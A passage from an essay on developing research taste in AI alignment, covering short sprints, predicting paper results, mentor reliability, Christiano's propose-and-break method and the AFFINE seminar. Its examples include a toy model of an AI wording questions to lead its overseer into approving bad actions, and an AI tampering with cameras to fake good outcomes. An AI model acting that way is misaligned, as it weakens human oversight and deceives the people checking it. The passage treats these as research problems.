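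The newcomer spends the first week on the smallest model that could prove this conjecture wrong. As before, the proposed action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. If the system asks neutrally, the user wrongly blocks 5% of good actions and wrongly approves 5% of bad ones. If it asks in a leading way, the user blocks only 1% of good actions but approves 40% of bad ones. These rates are invented. The expected value is 9(1 − *g*) − *b*, where *g* is the share of good actions the user blocks and *b* is the share of bad actions the user approves. This gives 8.50 for the neutral wording and 8.51 for the leading one.

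The prediction was wrong. The leading wording makes the user let through eight times as many bad actions, but the system still slightly prefers it because it also makes the user let through more good actions, which are nine times as common as bad ones.

In the second week, the writer looks for a case where the new result fails. The system might be overconfident, believing that 90% of its proposed actions are good when only 80% are. The neutral wording is then worth 7.50 and the leading wording 7.12, but the system still chooses to lead the user because it believes the 90% figure. This suggests the conjecture that systems which overestimate their own reliability will tend to ask questions in ways that weaken the check on them. The writer spends the remaining days finding out whether anyone has already published this conjecture and working out which assumptions it needs.

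Nanda recommends spending at least an hour on a written review after every small project, covering what worked, what went wrong and what to do differently. Here the writer would record how the prediction failed, and that they still don't know whether wording changes real users' decisions by anything like this much. If it doesn't, the conjecture may be true but unimportant. After a sprint of one or two weeks, Nanda's default is to move on unless the project is going very well.

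### When the mentor is wrong

Someone who learns to match a mentor's rankings has learned to predict the mentor, who may be mistaken. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), 25 human experts predicted which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance, while an AI system trained for the task was right 64.4% of the time. Mentors may be better at telling whether a question is worth asking, which is a broader skill than predicting which method will score higher, but a newcomer has no way to check.

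Reviewers also overlook weaknesses in an idea until somebody carries it out. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) compared reviewers' opinions of research ideas, some from AI models and some from people, before and after other people had carried them out. Beforehand, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and seldom discussed the details of the experiment. Once they had results, they noticed weaknesses they had missed. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the average effectiveness score of the AI ideas fell from 6.00 to 4.13, while that of the human ideas barely changed, from 4.83 to 4.78. The people carrying out the ideas had changed only about three experimental details per project, so their changes don't explain the drop.

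The final difference between the two groups was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. Still, the drop is a reason for newcomers to be wary of filling their lists with a model's suggestions, since a mentor may well overrate them. The human average changed much less, but large errors about individual ideas can cancel out in an average.

In the example above, the writer and the mentor put 11 of the 15 pairs of questions in the same order. If the mentor picks the better of two questions 65% of the time, and the writer is equally likely to disagree whether the mentor is right or wrong, the writer picks the better question about 57% of the time. Copying the mentor perfectly would raise that only to 65%. Asking a second mentor helps less than one might hope, given how little the experienced researchers in TASTE agreed before talking to each other.

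Some researchers think juniors shouldn't listen to mentors at all. Olah quotes Christian Szegedy, who said that most of his research errors came from heeding the criticisms of mentors he respected, and that people had initially dismissed most of his best work. Sergey Gorbunov gave graduate students similar advice, and noted that the advice could also be applied to itself. Olah saw a lot of truth in Szegedy's view but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are rarely asked for advice.

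In another of Olah's exercises, the newcomer keeps their old lists of ideas, watches for other people trying them, and compares the results with what they expected. This feedback doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Someone who lists twenty ideas every three months has eighty after a year. If other researchers try one in ten of them, that person learns eight outcomes without running any projects. Running their own four-month projects might give them three a year. Olah admits that it can be uncomfortable to see someone else publish your idea.

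Olah also suggests interviewing researchers about how they choose problems, reading the history of science, and stating the strongest version of a rival school's view. Arguing a rival's case should be especially useful to distillers, who may have absorbed an author's assumptions while explaining that author's work. Olah called the whole list a rough note, and thought some of it had helped him and, occasionally, someone he mentored.

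### Guessing the result before reading it

Published papers can also give quick feedback. Nanda suggests reading a paper's introduction, stopping to predict the methods and main results, and then reading on to see where the paper differs from the predictions and why. Distillers already read papers closely, so this adds little work.

A reader of a conceptual paper can stop after the definitions and write down the theorem they expect. Someone who tried this with Conant and Ashby's paper might predict that a good regulator must contain a detailed copy of the system it controls. They would then see that the actual theorem is much weaker, and could treat their prediction as a conjecture and ask what extra assumptions would make it true.

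The evidence for this exercise is thin. In research on self-explanation, prompts to anticipate the next step had the largest effect, but that result comes from only one comparison. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a suggestive result from machine learning. A small model learned from past results to predict which of two ideas would do better on a benchmark, and its accuracy rose from 20% to 77%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the untrained model was probably failing at something basic, such as giving its answer in the right form, and part of the gain may come from fixing that. But 77% is well above chance, so past outcomes contain patterns that a learner can pick up. The result doesn't show whether a person could pick them up from a few dozen papers.

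Most published papers report something that worked, so guessing their results gives little practice at recognising unproductive questions. Papers that compare several methods are better practice, because the reader can guess which ones failed.

### Proposing a solution and breaking it

In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano describes alternating between proposing a method for training a safe AI system and telling a plausible story about how that method could go badly wrong. Newcomers can use this as an exercise. Mark Xu's loop follows the same pattern.

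One sequence of proposals begins with a system that predicts what would happen under each possible plan and shows people the result as video. People rate the videos, and the system follows the plan they would like best. Christiano objects that the system might find a plan that tampers with the cameras, so that the video looks excellent whatever is really happening. The next proposal adds AI assistants that point out consequences people have missed. But cameras never show some important facts, such as what code a computer is running, and the assistants may be unable to extract them from the system's model of the world. A third proposal restricts the search to models of the world that people can understand.

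Christiano then attacked the third proposal with a stranger story. People might end up with a model that describes everything as atoms and predicts the video correctly, without showing how the atoms relate to anything people care about. The story turned out to be inconsistent, because a computer can't simulate in full detail a world that includes the computer itself. But when he replaced the atoms with something less detailed but still alien to people, the problem came back. A newcomer could go wrong here by rejecting the proposal because of the inconsistent story, or by accepting it without trying to repair the story.

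In the comments, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano knows when a failure story is good enough that he should go back to looking for a new method. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until something shows that it isn't. That low bar makes sense for him because he wants methods that work even in the worst case. A newcomer who applied it to an ordinary project would reject almost every method.

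Like Xu's loop, the exercise trains people to form conjectures more than to choose problems, because the goal stays fixed. It can still produce a new problem when every proposal seems to fail. Christiano then looks for a general reason, and why a whole class of methods can't work is a new research question. He acknowledges that his stories are harder to state precisely than the counterexamples of ordinary computer science, where a theorist can write out the exact network on which an algorithm runs slowly. He compares them to early cryptography, in which people described how someone might learn a secret before they had a precise definition of security.

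*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* treats the process as a game in which Builder proposes plans and Breaker raises objections, informally at first and formally later. If Breaker thinks a vague plan will fail however the details are filled in, Breaker should give a counterexample if possible, and not just demand the details. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* offers newcomers a version with published proposals and criticisms to consult for inspiration. A distiller could play the game before reading a paper by trying to solve its problem, then check whether the paper's solution survives the same objections.

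### Borrowing a problem

Nanda advises newcomers to put off choosing problems for the first few months. Feedback on that skill is the slowest, so he tells them to start with skills that give faster feedback, such as running experiments, and to "cheat" by borrowing a question.

He allows newcomers at most a month to learn the basics. They then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. At three days per project, they could finish five in three weeks. He tells them not to worry about write-ups at this stage, whereas Dovetail's fellows wrote explainers while they were still learning the basics. After the throwaway projects, newcomers move on to sprints of one or two weeks.

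The usual way to borrow a question is to reproduce one important result from a paper, change one thing, predict what will happen and check. One paper Nanda suggests traced AI models' refusals to a single direction in their internal activity. Repeating that analysis on another model is easy because the newcomer can reuse the data, but looking for a direction that controls something other than refusal is harder.

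*AGI safety career advice* recommends the same sequence for experimental research, and says that it teaches people to implement algorithms, debug experiments and interpret results. Those are mainly execution skills, but newcomers also practise choosing a small problem when they decide what to change, and forming a conjecture when they predict the effect. They can test that conjecture within days. In conceptual research, they can do the equivalent by rebuilding a proof and weakening one of its assumptions, which is how Harwood and Cifuentes got their results.

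Nanda reports that newcomers to his field who work with him through MATS often publish at a leading conference within a few months. He chose those people and advised them every week, so the schedule alone doesn't explain their success. His field also suits such a schedule because its experiments are quick and need few resources.

John Wentworth's MATS participants instead worked on choosing problems from the start. Garrett, Chu and Johannes report in *How (not) to choose a research project* that the first week was for choosing a project, and that they spent the first day just on strategies for finding a good one. This gave them practice that newcomers don't get when they are given a problem. They settled on finding a general method for making intuitive concepts precise. They would begin with concepts such as roundness, or whether a piece of cloth is in a pile, and hoped the method would eventually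 work for concepts such as agency. But this was a very large question for three newcomers to take on after a week, and they could not expect to learn quickly whether they had chosen well.

### How long should someone stay with a question?

Ethan Perez, who runs experiments on AI models at Anthropic, explained in a 2024 interview how he picks projects. Sometimes he starts from a problem he wants to solve, but often he starts from something that seems to be working and tests it for a day or less, perhaps just by sending a model a few messages. He then writes up the motivation and first results and sends them to people whose judgement he respects. He writes about two pages for a fuller plan. The most useful comment at that stage is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded.

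He is wary of projects where a round of experiments takes more than a day, and warier still if the first result needs a month of preparation. He also tries to keep an alternative in mind, because a slow project always looks worth continuing until there is a better one to compare it with. He was once paying people to write test questions about whether AI models seek power, and each round took about a week. He spent a weekend getting a model to write the questions, ended up with hundreds of tests, and dropped the other project he had been working on.

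One reader of the interview thought this approach would lead to mediocre projects. If researchers follow whatever is quick and whatever people are already discussing, the reader argued, their results will be publishable, but somebody else would have produced much the same thing. Perez replied that they probably disagreed about whether alignment is short of ideas or of people to carry them out. The objection matters more to someone who wants to start a research direction than to someone who wants to contribute to an existing one. Perez himself said that his approach suits junior researchers less well unless a mentor supplies the general direction, and that conceptual questions need more thought before any experiment.

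Chi Nguyen's *How to do conceptual research* (2024) describes a much slower process, based on an interview with Caspar Oesterheld, who studies decision theory and bargaining between AI systems. Over two years, Oesterheld spent the equivalent of six months of full-time work on how two groups with powerful AI might bargain. He kept returning to the idea of giving an AI system values that would strengthen its bargaining position, and kept concluding that this was just another way of being aggressive. During one conversation he wondered whether the change could be made harmless to the other side. That led to surrogate goals, in which a system cares about something unimportant so that anyone who threatens it will target that instead of what its owners value.

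By Perez's standards, Oesterheld should have switched long before then. Oesterheld thinks that revisiting familiar arguments is normal, and that he would have missed the new branch if he had refused to. He spent most of that time on narrower projects, though, such as modelling the effects of moral advocacy in China, because it is hard to think only at a very general level for months. He kept at least a tenth of his research time for the general problem, which for a full-time researcher is half a day a week.

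His other ideas came differently. One was a reason for distant agents who reason alike to cooperate without contact. He thought of it within about a day of a phone call, although the finished report took two years. Another began with the precise question of how to build an agent that follows a particular theory of rational choice. He read about prediction markets and found an economics paper with almost the right framework, but it relied on randomisation, which his agent couldn't use. He and Vincent Conitzer then worked out an alternative.

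Distillers can copy that last approach most easily. They decide what they need, look for a published method that nearly provides it, and find the feature that doesn't fit. Patience is harder to recommend on this evidence, because Nguyen chose to interview someone whose patience had paid off. Others may have repeatedly gone over the same arguments for six months and found nothing.

### A month of teaching one another

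A newcomer who wants to understand alignment before choosing problems or forming conjectures could spend a month learning it, partly by teaching others. AFFINE's *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)* invited applicants to a Czech country house from 28 April to 28 May 2026 to focus on "learning and distillation" rather than new research, and thirty people took part. Participants would read about a topic, discuss it, and then teach it to someone else, usually one to one.

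The organisers thought most programmes push newcomers towards whatever they can finish in a few months, which in an unsettled field means accepting someone else's definition of the problem. They also thought there were too few good mentors, and that following one discourages initiative. So they built an app where participants could list topics they were willing to explain. They expected teaching to make people reorganise their own understanding as well as pass it on.

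AFFINE's organisers admit in their account of the month that it was hard to stop people from chasing output. They told participants that nobody would judge them on results or on how many concepts they learned, but participants didn't believe it and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. Participants had some reason for suspicion, because the call for applications had announced that, if funding allowed, about ten people would go on to a year-long fellowship, with selection depending partly on how well they collaborated. The organisers say it finally helped to tell people plainly that the goal was ambitious theory and that they should not expect to make much headway on it in a month.

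On average, participants later scored the seminar 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it, 8.6 for its effect on their model of the alignment problem, 8.1 for its effect on their mental state, and 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity. These scores are impressive for a first attempt, but they come from people who had enjoyed a free month together, there was no comparison group, and none of the questions concerned new research directions. The organisers said they couldn't measure whether people had learned to think more freely.

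Before the seminar began, Johannes Mayer raised a deeper objection in a comment on AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026). He had tried to teach alignment research and found that people would not seriously attempt the hard problems. Some drifted to easier ones, while others studied mathematics or read other people's work, which is difficult but has a clear path. Mateusz Bagiński, who designed the programme, answered that knowing the existing work shows people which approaches predictably fail. He said the fellowship would spend the rest of the year on the missing skills, though he didn't expect most people to acquire them.

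After the seminar, AFFINE was still raising money and hoping to start a longer fellowship, so it had not yet tested the part of its plan meant to teach original research. The organisers scheduled a second seminar for January and wanted to add workshops on skills such as proposing solutions and finding ways they fail. They also planned to introduce the hard problems earlier and leave more unscheduled time for whiteboard discussions.

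### When to stop writing explainers

Given Mayer's complaint, anyone about to begin another explainer could ask whether they chose it because it would teach them something or because they know how to do it. It is probably the latter if they can already predict most of a paper's steps, or if readers now correct only the wording. Another bad sign is that the open questions at the end of their explainer just repeat the paper's. A third explainer of the same author's work may even do some harm if it makes that author's methods seem like the only ones.

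The clearest sign that a writer should move from explainers to research is that their earlier explainers raised many questions they have never tried to answer. Spending two weeks on one of those questions would probably teach them more than writing another explainer. Perez has seen many junior researchers spend a month reading about alignment and become discouraged because they find a convincing criticism of every idea. He would rather they spent an hour on a quick experiment and kept reading alongside it.

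None of this applies to people who want to explain things for a living. Several of the seminar's participants worked in governance or public communication, or wanted to, and the organisers at first saw this as a flaw in a theory programme. They changed their minds when those participants said the month had been much more useful to them than governance events. One of the seminar's original aims was to have more people who could explain the problem properly to governments.

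An explainer by a specialist is worth writing if it helps readers, even if the specialist learns little from it. Routine summaries are a poor choice now that AI models can produce them on request. Explaining a result that hardly anyone understands, such as the computer-checked proof about natural latents, is a better choice.
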